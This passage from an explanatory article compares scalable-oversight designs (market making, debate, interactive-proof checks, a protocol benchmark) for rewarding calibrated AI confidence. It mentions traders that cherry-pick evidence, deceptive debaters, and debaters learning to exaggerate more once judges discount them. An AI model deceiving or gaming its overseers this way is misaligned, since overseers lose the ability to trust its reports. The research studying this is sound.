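But the first model is still predicting a person. Suppose 80 of 100 coins show heads, and a human who can look at only ten assumes that half of the other 90 are heads. If eight of the ten are heads, the human's estimate is 8 + 45, or 53. A model that knows the answer is 80 should still predict 53. A trader could also choose which ten coins to show and claim to have picked them at random. Another argument could in principle expose this, but only if the human hears and believes it.

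Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a version with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, using the same model in both roles. One copy gave a probability with its reasons, the other argued against it as the trader, and the first revised its judgement. The exchange ended after ten judgements or once the last three were within 20 percentage points of one another. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the first answer to the last.

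| Benchmark | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +2.7 points | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| Common sense | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Ethics: everyday morality | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Ethics: justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The gains varied widely between models. Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model improved by 20 points on the justice questions, while OpenAI's two open models got slightly worse on four of the five benchmarks. Gho and colleagues report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own starting point.

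These results provide little evidence about whether market making rewards calibrated doubt. Gho and colleagues only prompted the models and did not train either one with rewards for good predictions or successful arguments. They measured whether the final answer was correct and did not report whether the stated probabilities were calibrated. A model could also meet their stopping rule while its probability still moved between 55% and 75%. Some of the gain may come from giving the model a chance to reconsider. They also assumed that the trader argued in good faith, which leaves out the cases that oversight most needs to handle.

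### What each design needs

The designs differ mainly in what overseers have to supply.

| Design | What overseers need | Tests with real models |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the model's stated confidence | True answers to the training questions | Trained models |
| Scoring readers' forecasts, or whether listeners accept the answer | True answers, and a simulated reader or listener | Trained models, then checks with people |
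| Cross-examination with probabilities | Many human judgements of one disputed step | None, theory only |
| Check for steady bias | Human judgements on a long run of reports | None, theory only |
| Prover-estimator debate | Stable arguments and a judge who can check one small claim | None, theory only |
| Li and colleagues' successor | Robust arguments, a judge for small claims and many repeated runs | None, theory only |
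| Market making | A judge who reaches sound conclusions from the arguments shown | Prompted models, no training |

The methods with the best evidence all rely on known answers, and the protocols meant for questions without them have hardly been tried. Developers could combine the two by training for calibration where answers are known and using small human checks elsewhere. This would depend on the model staying calibrated on questions that nobody can score. Results on new subjects are encouraging, but researchers can only test this on questions whose answers they know.

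Using many small checks can also lead a person to reject true claims, because each check is another chance to make a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses a person who accepts one AI system's claim only after it passes a series of checks. If a false claim has an even chance of passing each check, it passes all five about 3% of the time. But if the system and the person handle each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim passes all five only 77% of the time. With ten checks, the false claim passes 0.1% of the time and the true claim 60%. Smaller checks improve this trade-off only if they are easier by enough to make up for the larger number of them. The paper's simulations used an AI model as the checker, so they don't show how reliable people would be.

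A judge could use a debater's track record to correct its stated probabilities without changing the debater. The judge would need the true answers to some past questions, and the debater would have to keep exaggerating by the same amount. A debater still in training might learn to exaggerate more once the judge started discounting its claims.

Researchers could compare some of these designs directly. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a measure called the agent score difference, which is how much better an agent does under a protocol by telling the truth than by deceiving. If the difference is near zero, the protocol gives a model little reason to prefer the truth. The paper comes with software for running the comparison and a demonstration on debate. With Michael and colleagues' logarithmic reward, the difference is 2 when the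 judge gives the true answer 80% probability.

With that reward, though, the measure can score an overconfident judge higher than a well-calibrated one. On questions where the better-supported answer is right 70% of the time, a judge who always gives it 70% produces an average difference of about 0.5, and a judge who always gives it 95% produces one of about 1.7. The second judge gives truthful agents a larger advantage on average but is badly calibrated. A benchmark for protocols that are supposed to reward doubt would also have to score the judge's and the debaters' probabilities against the true answers.
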